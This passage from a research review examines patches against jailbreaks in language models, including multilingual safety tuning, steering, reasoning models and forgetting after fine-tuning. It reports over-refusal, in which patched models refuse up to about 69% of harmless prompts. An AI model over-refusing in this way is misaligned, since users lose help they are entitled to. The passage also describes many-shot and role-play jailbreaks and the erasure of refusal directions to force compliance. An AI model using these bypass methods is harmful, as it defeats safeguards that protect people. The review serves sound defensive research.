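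Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples reduced refusals of harmless questions to 24.5% and improved the quality of the Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues credit the more varied wording. That would fit Kim and Kim's finding that varied refusals do less damage than stock ones, although the amount of data also changed here.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse in fluent Hausa and that DPO teaches it when to refuse. The second claim is doubtful because DPO seems to have undone most of what SFT had taught. After DPO on the corrected examples, every score, including the very poor one for language quality, was within two percentage points of the original model's. The printed answers are also close to the original model's. For example, both versions replied in Chinese when asked about *dahu*, a millet dish. The fall in false refusals to 11.0% therefore probably reflects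 a return to the original garbled answers.

The judge's labels are also uncertain. It was told to count an unhelpful non-answer as a refusal, so the 9.6% for the original model includes answers in the wrong language. It also rated a fluent answer about *dahu* as helpful even though the answer described an animal-care organisation. The rise to 40.5% is large enough that some judging errors would not erase it, but native speakers would have to check how many of those answers were real refusals.

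### Singlish, and what DPO needs

DPO reduced over-refusal in MSafeTemp but increased it in Singlish, an English creole from Singapore that draws on Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used posts from Singaporean forums to train SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages. They put the posts into prompts, half of which were safe and half unsafe. For the training responses, they used refusals written by GPT-4o for the unsafe prompts and SEA-Lion's own answers for the safe ones.

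They compared SFT and DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, while KTO can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. The safe prompts had only one answer each, so DPO could not use them.

| Training | Did the last stage include safe prompts? | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | Yes | 98.5% | 1.2% |
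| SFT, then KTO | Yes | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | No | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | No | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO alone | No | 92.7% | 69.4% |

The two KTO rows show that leaving out the safe prompts caused the refusals. The model refused 1.0% of harmless requests when trained with those prompts and 30.6% when trained without them, while protection barely differed. An initial round of SFT on a balanced dataset didn't prevent these refusals. The effect of safe prompts also explains why DPO helped in MSafeTemp, where about nine in ten of Apertus's preference pairs taught it to answer harmless prompts.

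The 1.2% after SFT is low, but the test was easy because its prompts came from the same collection as the training data. Lim and colleagues wrote 21 templates to turn posts into prompts, then dropped ten from the safe half because those wordings drew unsafe answers even with harmless posts, so the model saw these ten wordings only with refusals. If the test set followed the same rule, as it seems to have done, it couldn't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests in those wordings.

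Singlish may also be an easier case than Hausa. SEA-Lion could already write Singlish, and much of its vocabulary is English, so the patch didn't have to teach the model both a language and a refusal policy.

### Training less than 1% of the weights

Another approach is to change only the parts of the model that produce refusals. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the small units in each layer of a model, that matter when the model refuses a harmful request but not when it answers an ordinary one. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they were active together mainly on harmful requests, or if changing the activity of the first clearly altered the second. They call the resulting set of linked neurons a safety pathway.

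Some links appeared in both English and other languages. When Miao and colleagues disabled these shared links in Llama 3.1 8B, attack success on one multilingual test rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Disabling the same number of random links had almost no effect.

The patch trains the model on harmful requests and refusals, in English and in translation, but changes only the weights in the English pathway, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of all weights, depending on the model. On Llama, the average attack success rate across five languages fell from 24.4% to 1.0% on one test and from 34.9% to 4.6% on another. In Swahili, it fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on the first test.

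Miao and colleagues report that the patch doesn't cause excessive refusals, but their results vary by model. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama and from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, they rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, or from about 4 to 14 of the 250 questions.

XSTest is in English, so these results don't show whether the models over-refuse in the patched languages. The only multilingual check used MMMLU, a translated set of exam questions, which seldom resemble harmful requests. Refusal rates on it stayed below 0.6% in all three models, but Llama's rose from zero to 0.56%, close to the half-point increase on ordinary requests that outweighed everything else in the earlier invented traffic example. Olmo's results under MSafeTemp show that over-refusal can stay flat in English while rising sharply elsewhere. Ruling that out here would require tests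 with borderline harmless prompts in Korean, Swahili and the other languages.

Miao and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Restricting the training to a pathway may well have prevented some over-refusal, but without that comparison the benefit is unknown.

### Does a patch carry over to other languages?

A language patch often protects languages that were not in it as well. In the MSafeTemp experiment, attack success on translated requests fell almost as much in the 16 unpatched languages as in the patched ones.

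| Attack success | 43 patched languages | 16 unpatched languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Over-refusal can spread to unpatched languages in the same way. In Olmo it rose by about 20 points in the patched languages and 12 in the unpatched ones. In Llama it rose by 0.2 points in the patched languages and 2.8 in the unpatched ones. This may be because Llama's training included harmless counterparts only in the patched languages, so refusal spread further than the correction did. Over-refusal rose by more than 10 points each in Welsh, Irish and Urdu but fell slightly in Catalan and Galician, and 16 languages are too few to settle the question.

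Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, offer an explanation for the spread. They computed a refusal direction from English prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had, and erased it while the model read harmful requests in 14 languages. Refusals fell sharply in all of them. When they instead erased a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, models complied with about 90% or more of harmful requests in the other languages. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, so a patch that strengthens refusal along one of them will probably strengthen it along the rest.

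The way a model carries out a refusal is "universal" across the fourteen languages, but its ability to recognize when a refusal is needed is much less so. With nothing erased, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones outside English. Making a model refuse more readily will therefore stop more harmful requests in Yoruba, but it will also block more harmless ones.

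They tested erasing the direction only on harmful requests. The results show that refusal is shared across languages, but not how a model responds to harmless requests after a patch strengthens refusal.

Results from 2026 limit the claim further. Joad and colleagues found more than one refusal direction. Before Olmo was patched, a shared refusal direction was not enough to make its safety in English carry over to other languages.

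Miao and colleagues tested more directly whether a patch transfers by training the English pathway on English examples only. In Gemma 2 9B, this cut attack success on their second multilingual test from 12.3% to 3.9%. In Qwen3 8B, attack success on that test was 23.4% after the English-only patch and 8.3% after one that also included translations. The Qwen baseline is unclear because the printed figures for the two tests seem to be swapped, but English-only training didn't lower attack success on this test under either reading.

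Patching Gemma in all languages but one, with each left out in turn, gave better results: attack success in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average. A patch in several languages seems more likely to spread to others than one in English alone, which agrees with MSafeTemp. A developer who patches Swahili should expect changes in Zulu too, and needs harmless test prompts in both.

### Gated steering instead of retraining

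If languages share a refusal direction, a developer could also leave the weights alone and add the direction while the model runs. Doing this for every request would make the model refuse harmless ones too, so gated steering adds it only when a second measurement suggests that the request is harmful:

$$x' = x + g(x)\,\alpha r, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x\cdot d > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

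This is the previous section's formula for strengthening refusal, with a gate $g$ added. The direction $d$ measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. The gate opens when that measurement passes the threshold $t$; otherwise, the original model handles the request. The developer can set a separate threshold for each language and remove the mechanism if it misfires.

The gate is the weak point. Suppose that harmfulness scores in each group of requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2, so a threshold of 6 separates them almost perfectly. In Welsh, the model tells them apart less well, and the averages are 5 and 3. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues describe this kind of difference between languages.

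| Threshold for Welsh | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests steered towards refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 50% |

The English threshold would leave Welsh almost unprotected. Lowering it until only 2% of harmful requests get through would push half of harmless Welsh requests towards refusal. That is worse than anything the MSafeTemp patch did to Olmo in a single language. Canesse and colleagues found that real steering can also do this kind of damage.

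Gated steering is therefore most attractive in languages where the model already distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones but doesn't refuse the harmful ones. Where it distinguishes them poorly, no threshold will help much, but retraining on matched harmful and harmless prompts might move the averages for the two groups apart.

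## Does a patch make a model less capable or less useful?

A patch can make a model less capable. Published losses range from nothing measurable to about two-thirds of a model's accuracy on reasoning tests. The largest came from long, forceful training on refusals alone.

A patch can damage a model in three ways. It may lower the model's scores on ability tests, worsen its answers to requests it still accepts, or remove the skill that the attack exploited. A role-play jailbreak works because the model is good at staying in character, so a patch can stop it by making the model bad at role-play. Similarly, the Hausa model that returned to garbled answers after DPO was safe because it could not answer coherently.

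### A patch against very long prompts

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, so that the model continues the pattern. It exploits in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. People rely on the same ability when they paste in twenty labelled customer complaints and ask the model to label the next one. A patch that weakened in-context learning could stop the attack but also break this ordinary use.

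Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, patched Llama 3.1 8B with about 4,000 examples. In the attack examples, a fake assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user between 8 and 65 times. The model learned to respond properly to the final message. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles, which they included to protect in-context learning. They trained all the weights, but for only one pass and at a low learning rate.

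At the longest attack lengths tested, the share of appropriate answers rose from 56% to 98% on harmful questions and from 4% to 100% on insults, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. On two sets of harmful questions from other sources, it rose from 71% to 99% and from 79% to 96%.

The patched model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts than the original model did, and at least as many of 200 toxic ones.

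In a test of in-context learning, the model received strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by 16 "evens" and "odds", with no instructions. It had to work out the rule from between 1 and 64 examples. The patched model did essentially as well as the original. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the average fell from 7.85 to 7.73 after the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

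A loss appeared only when the judges compared two answers side by side. The table shows how often each judge chose each model's answer as more appropriate.

| Type of conversation | Sonnet: original | Sonnet: patched | GPT-4: original | GPT-4: patched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real user conversations (Chatbot Arena) | 53% | 22% | 53% | 18% |
| Long friendly conversations | 52% | 23% | 59% | 20% |
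| Harmful requests after a series of refusals | 15% | 67% | 11% | 70% |

The patched model wrote better refusals that addressed the particular request, while the original model's were short and generic. But in ordinary conversation, the judges preferred the original. Ackerman and Panickssery read some of the answers and noticed that the patched model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw one answer at a time, they rated the two models equally appropriate. The difference may therefore be mostly stylistic, though a user who wanted an explanation would still notice it.

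### How far the many-shot result generalizes

This experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that every patch makes a model less useful. But many-shot jailbreaking may be unusually easy to patch, because the prompt contains dozens of openly harmful or abusive exchanges. A well-disguised role-play prompt contains much less evidence of an attack.

The tests also left out the harmless prompts that most resemble the attack. For example, a content moderator might paste in forty labeled abusive messages and ask the model to classify the next one. A patched model could refuse that request and still do well on strings of ones and zeros, particularly since its training included number puzzles.

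The experiment had no control run, so the fall in over-refusal may have come from the ordinary conversations instead of the attack examples. Those conversations could also explain the change in style, because the model was learning to imitate them. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set would reduce the problem.

The model could read only 8,192 tokens, enough for about 48 harmful exchanges. The paper projects that, for one dataset, the attack would start working again at around 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. Many newer models accept longer prompts, so protecting them may take more training on longer attacks. This experiment doesn't show whether that training would make them less capable or less useful.

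### How much DPO a model can take

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) increased the amount of patch data until some models broke down. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with 20 attack styles, including past tense and several kinds of role-play, so it covers far more than one jailbreak class. For each of four models, they built DPO pairs from attacks that had worked on that model, using safe answers written by a different model.

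The full training set lowered attack success by 10 to 30 percentage points on styles and topics that were not in the training data. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 2.5 7B, which improved steadily. Three of the models eventually showed side effects:

| Model | Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% near 4,000 | Written answers scored much lower; the other benchmarks held steady |
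| Llama 3.1 8B | Reached 35% on the full set and 70% on the hard subset by 50,000 pairs | Written answers scored lower from 10,000 pairs; the other benchmarks stayed fairly stable |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Stable up to 100,000 pairs | About 10% lower on the other benchmarks at 100,000 pairs |

The lower scores for written answers don't necessarily mean that the Llama models knew less. The scoring method, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so refusals and correct answers in a new style both score lower. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that refusals explain the drop in the 70B model. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize", which would also count an answer that apologizes and then helps. A habit of opening with an apology could therefore have both lowered the ROUGE score and raised the measured refusal rate.

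The researchers could not explain why Llama 70B and Qwen 72B reacted so differently. Both had the same learning rate and batch size. According to their developers' reports, both were pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and went through DPO before release. The Llama models responded faster to the safety training. After 1,000 pairs, the 8B Llama was already safer than the 72B Qwen, and the 70B Llama ended up both the safest of the four and the most prone to over-refusal. Qwen may have avoided over-refusal partly because the same training changed its behaviour less. The safe amount of patch data differs between models, as does the right number of lookalikes, so a developer has to retest as the training set grows.

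Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend leaving safe data out of the training mix because adding general preference data raised attack success in every test. But they judged those mixtures only by attack success. In the patches against single attack styles, leaving out harmless data was a major cause of over-refusal, so following this advice could worsen over-refusal in Llama 70B.

### Lower maths scores after a language patch

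Neuwinger and colleagues measured ability before and after their MSafeTemp training. Each cell shows the original chat model's score, then its score after SFT, then its score after SFT and DPO.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
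| Olmo 3 7B | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Maths scores fell more than exam knowledge scores in all four models, and nearly all of the loss came from SFT. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of the general instruction data, but elsewhere they blame how aggressive the SFT was. The missing control run on the general data alone would have helped test the first explanation.

Their runs from base models without the general data offer some evidence for their suspicion about that data. Training on the safety data alone left the GSM8K score almost unchanged in Llama (56.0 to 56.3) and raised it in Olmo (75.4 to 80.8). In Apertus v1.5, the score fell from 67.6 to 66.8 with the safety data alone and to 58.0 with the full mix. The older Apertus doesn't fit as well, because its score fell by about 5 points with or without the general data. The general data also helped the older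 Apertus on a test of following instructions, where it scored 67.8 with the data and 46.8 without it.

The same model was also patched at two stages of its developer's training. The table shows GSM8K scores before and after SFT on the full mix for an early chat version, which had been through only the developer's own SFT, and for the finished chat model.

| Model | Early chat version | Finished chat model |
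|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 56.8 → 49.2 | 63.3 → 50.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 76.9 → 72.8 | 80.2 → 72.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1 → 76.0 | 83.0 → 75.6 |

The finished models started 3 to 7 points ahead of the early versions and ended at about the same score. The new training seems to have erased the maths gains from the developers' last stage of training. If so, part of the loss comes from retraining a finished model at this scale, whatever the safety examples contain. Apertus was trained on about 2.3 million examples and the other two families on 400,000 or more, so a patch with a few thousand examples may well erase less.

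### The safety tax on reasoning models

Training a reasoning model on refusals can disrupt the long reasoning it writes before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, showed that this disruption can be severe in s1.1-32B, an open model whose reasoning training had made it much less safe. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions in two ways. The DirectRefusal dataset gave every question the same short thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain gave longer reasoning before a safe answer.

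| Version of the model | Average accuracy, maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at maths and science than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points and removed only about half the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

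The training was harsh, as it used only harmful questions, repeated them five times and changed all the weights at a learning rate fifty times that of the many-shot patch. A model that sees thousands of examples in which thinking stops after one stock sentence could easily learn to stop early on maths problems too. The training also aimed to restore safety in general, which is a bigger job than patching one class of jailbreak. Still, a developer who patches a reasoning model with stock refusals risks the same kind of damage.

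In another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by only 1 point. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

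| Safety dataset | Accuracy after training on the original text | Accuracy after training on the rewritten text |
|---|---:|---:|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered most of the lost accuracy, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. A simpler possible explanation than familiar wording is that the model could replace DirectRefusal's one fixed thought with many different ones, so the training no longer taught it to stop thinking after a stock sentence. Rewriting STAR-1, which already contained careful reasoning about safety policies, helped much less.

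The scores also depend on response length, because Xie and colleagues capped the reasoning and answer at 5,000 tokens combined. The original s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one broad exam, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size, perhaps because it often ran out of tokens.

### Can a developer avoid the tax?

The simplest proposal for preserving capability is to train fewer weights, as LoRA does. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), LoRA training on refusals made models about as safe as training all the weights did, and kept their reasoning close to the original level. Even the smallest possible LoRA update was enough. But *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that LoRA training on SafeChain lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by about 20%, even when reasoning problems were mixed into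 the training data. So LoRA doesn't protect reasoning with every kind of safety data.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested five existing safety methods on small DeepSeek reasoning models and found a much smaller loss of capability than Huang and colleagues had. The original 7B model averaged 65.5 on maths, coding and knowledge tests, and the methods lowered that to between 60.0 and 63.5. They lowered the 14B model's score by between 1 and 9 points.

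Their own method mixes reasoning problems into the safety training and compares two gradients at each step. A gradient gives the direction in which a small weight change affects a loss the most. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of $g_s$ that would make reasoning worse:

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

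For example, if the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is −0.6 and the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$. The update still trains safety along the second axis but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient along the first. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps and for the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mix.

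After this training, the 7B model averaged 64.8 and the 14B model scored slightly higher than before. Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax, but the 7B model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which the average doesn't show. Without the gradient correction, it fell to 32.5, so the correction recovered little of the loss.

Over-refusal was a bigger problem. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless borderline prompts, which rose to 47.7% after training without harmless lookalikes and 22.3% after training with them. The model that lost almost no ability appears to be the one that refused nearly half of these prompts, because the safety scores published with its ability scores match the version trained without lookalikes.

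In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made VibeThinker-3B safer using only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless. At each step, their method creates 30 randomly altered copies of the model, grades their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. It also keeps pulling the weights back towards their original values.

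The repair reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved only one fewer of 200 maths problems. When training did not pull the weights towards their original values, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8% and the model solved three fewer problems. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the model solved ten fewer problems and safety barely changed, but that method used different training data, so the comparison isn't fair. The result comes from one model, one training run and one maths test, and Latif and colleagues did not properly test over-refusal. The repair also left nearly two-thirds of the unsafe responses, so a more complete one might reduce capability more.

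## Why can later training undo safety training?

The reasoning model in the safety tax experiment had lost much of its caution while learning to reason. This is called forgetting, when a model loses a behaviour it learned earlier as training moves on to something else. A patch can make a model forget earlier safety training, and later training can make it forget the patch too.

### How one update raises another loss

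A training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of that loss, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on the old behaviour, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step is $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, and it changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\; g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

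where $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves. If the two behaviours depended on separate weights, both terms would be zero and nothing would be forgotten. In a language model they share weights.

The first term covers direct conflict. Suppose the old behaviour is refusing, with gradient $g_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, and the new data has gradient $g_{\text{new}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Ignoring curvature, one training step on the new data with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the new loss by about 0.1 and raises the refusal loss by about 0.06.

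The second term matters because a model that has just finished safety training is near a minimum of its safety loss. There, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the new gradient has little to conflict with, but almost any change to the weights increases the safety loss. New data can therefore damage refusals even when it doesn't oppose them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how much it matters whether training examples conflict with safety. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With random examples, attack success rose from 6.2% to 76.2%. With the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it still rose to 52.7%. A second selection method helped less, and not in every model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise reports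 that leaving out the examples with the largest gradients preserved safety well in Qwen models but only modestly in Llama 3.1.

Guo and colleagues attribute the forgetting to curvature. After training on the 100 examples, the safety loss in the last layer was 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes as before, while the loss on science questions was only 1.2 times as sensitive. But they computed this sensitivity from the gradients of refusals, which grow whenever a model becomes less likely to refuse, so the increase may be a result of the forgetting rather than its cause.

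### Shallow safety training

In 2023, Qi and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning on harmless, common instruction datasets such as Alpaca weakened refusals, even though nobody intended it. Two explanations followed in 2024. One is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, an idea that *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits to a second paper by Qi and colleagues. An answer that opens with "I can't help" almost always goes on to refuse, just as one that opens with "1." almost always goes on to give a list. Every ordinary training example teaches the model an opening that isn't a refusal, so later training keeps changing the few words that safety depends on.

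The other explanation is that safety depends on a small part of the model. Several studies that Guo and colleagues summarise traced refusal to a very small number of neurons, layers and directions. If that is right, an update can disrupt most of the model's safety behaviour while leaving nearly all of its knowledge intact.

### Refusals as outliers

Neither explanation says why refusals should be more fragile than other things a model learns. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that the trouble is the answers developers train on. A stock refusal is unlike anything else the model writes, in two respects. It is improbable under the original model, and it barely depends on the question. The first can be measured with perplexity:

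$$\text{PPL}(r \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r \mid x)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the answer, $|r|$ is its length in tokens and $x$ is the prompt. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. They measured the second by how much the answers to different prompts overlap.

Researchers first gave two chat models 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to normal prompts and more than 20% of answers to harmful prompts. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful prompts began the same way.

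Next they trained models to give one of three answers to harmful prompts: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, or a safe answer written for that prompt. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on prompts they hadn't seen. So a model can learn to refuse the same way it would learn any other fixed sentence. This isn't surprising, since a constant output is the easiest kind to learn, and it doesn't yet show anything about forgetting.

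A comparison of gradients supports the same conclusion. On four harmful prompts, the fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as the prompt-specific answers (58.6 against 7.3), and the irrelevant fixed sentence produced one nearly as large as the refusal (54.4). Training has to change the model a lot to make it produce a stock refusal, whereas a natural safe answer is already close to what it would write. Heavy overfitting to refusals can itself make a model easier for later training to disrupt.

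### Training on more ordinary safe answers

The main experiment tested whether safety training lasts longer when it uses "natural" answers. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models, each on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The safe answers were either stock refusals, the usual answers of a chat model, or natural answers, in which a chat model considered why the request was harmful and responded accordingly. The researchers then trained each model on 10,000 more harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after this further training.

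| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stock refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Chat model's usual answers | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| Natural answers | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural answers ended up safest in all three cases, but they also started out safest. A fairer measure of retention is the number of safe answers after the last stage as a share of the number before it. By that measure, natural answers beat stock refusals on all three models: 58% to 50% on Qwen, 33% to 18% on Mistral, and 61% to 35% on Llama. The chat model's usual answers kept 68% on Qwen, 33% on Mistral, and 50% on Llama, so natural answers beat them only on Llama. Much of the benefit of natural answers therefore seems to come from avoiding a handful of fixed sentences.

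Maths training gave a clearer result. Three passes through the GSM8K school maths problems cut the share of harmful requests refused from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on natural answers. The first model kept about a quarter of its refusals, and the second kept about half.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the perplexity half of their account more directly, by varying which answers from a pool of safe candidates they used as the preferred ones in DPO training. When they picked the least probable candidates, harmful answers rose from 12.9% to 65.8% after the Alpaca stage. When they picked the most probable ones, harmful answers rose from 14.8% to 58.6%. The direction of the difference matches their prediction, but the difference is small compared with the overall rise in harmful answers. Across all their SFT models,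 perplexity correlated only weakly with the loss of safety ($r = 0.28$), and they acknowledge that they did not separate its effect from those of length, variety and relevance to the prompt.

The natural answers didn't reduce over-refusal. The model trained on them refused 9.6% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 9.2% for the model trained on stock refusals. Kim and Kim had found that answers that name the request cut over-refusal a lot, so wording that survives later training may not also reduce over-refusal.

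The experiment also tested whether training on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals would remedy shallow safety training. In eight of nine comparisons, models trained on these examples gave more harmful answers after the Alpaca stage than models trained without them. All the SFT runs started from base models, so, as with Kim and Kim's work, a patch to a finished chat model might gain less.

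### When later data resembles the safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (ACL, 2026), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues argue that safety training collapses more easily when the later training data resembles the safety data. They reason that safety training on a narrow range of text gives the model a narrow habit, which training on more text from that range overwrites.

To test this, they built chat models from base versions of Llama 2, using different safety examples for each. They represented every example by the model's activations at its last token and ranked the safety examples by cosine similarity to the data of a later task. One model trained on the 5,000 most similar examples, another on the 5,000 least similar, and a third on a random 5,000. All of them then trained on the later task, either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The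 rates of harmful answers below come from the 2025 preprint.

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 safety examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

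In every row, the models trained on the least similar safety data gave the fewest harmful answers after later training, and the same was true in four more comparisons with 1,000 examples each. That consistency is the best evidence for the claim, because the individual gaps are small, at 3 to 5 points for the 7B model on a test of a few hundred prompts. Part of the largest gap, 10.3 points in the last row, existed before any later training, when the 13B models trained on the most similar data gave about 6 points more harmful answers on average than those trained on the least similar.

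The last column matters more to a developer. Using all the safety data beat the best subset by 6 to 17 points, so it would be a mistake to throw out examples because they resemble a later task. The finding about similarity is more useful for deciding which later training to check most carefully. It would also help explain a pattern in Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. With the same amount of LoRA training, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven chat models, while GSM8K did so in only one of the seven models. Alpaca's general instructions look more like the requests in safety data than GSM8K's maths problems do, though Cao and colleagues didn't measure the similarity.

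### How much safety does useful training cost?

Many of these numbers come from fine-tuned models that no developer would release. When Guo and colleagues used 100 examples to raise the attack success rate against Llama to about 75%, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0. They describe this loss of general ability as mild by comparison, but a customer who paid for the fine-tuning would not accept it.

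*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument. Researchers often choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the layers to train more or less arbitrarily, and each choice changes how much safety is lost. The paper proposes first choosing a goal, such as accuracy on the new task, then finding the settings that reach it, and only then measuring safety.

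Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models with LoRA. Harmful answers usually became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then less common, while task accuracy kept rising. By the last pass, which usually had the best accuracy, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started. For the most accurate versions trained on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers went from 5.1% to 6.9% in Llama and from 6.8% to 7.0% in Qwen. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported more damage than a developer who kept the most accurate version would see. The researchers could not explain the recovery.

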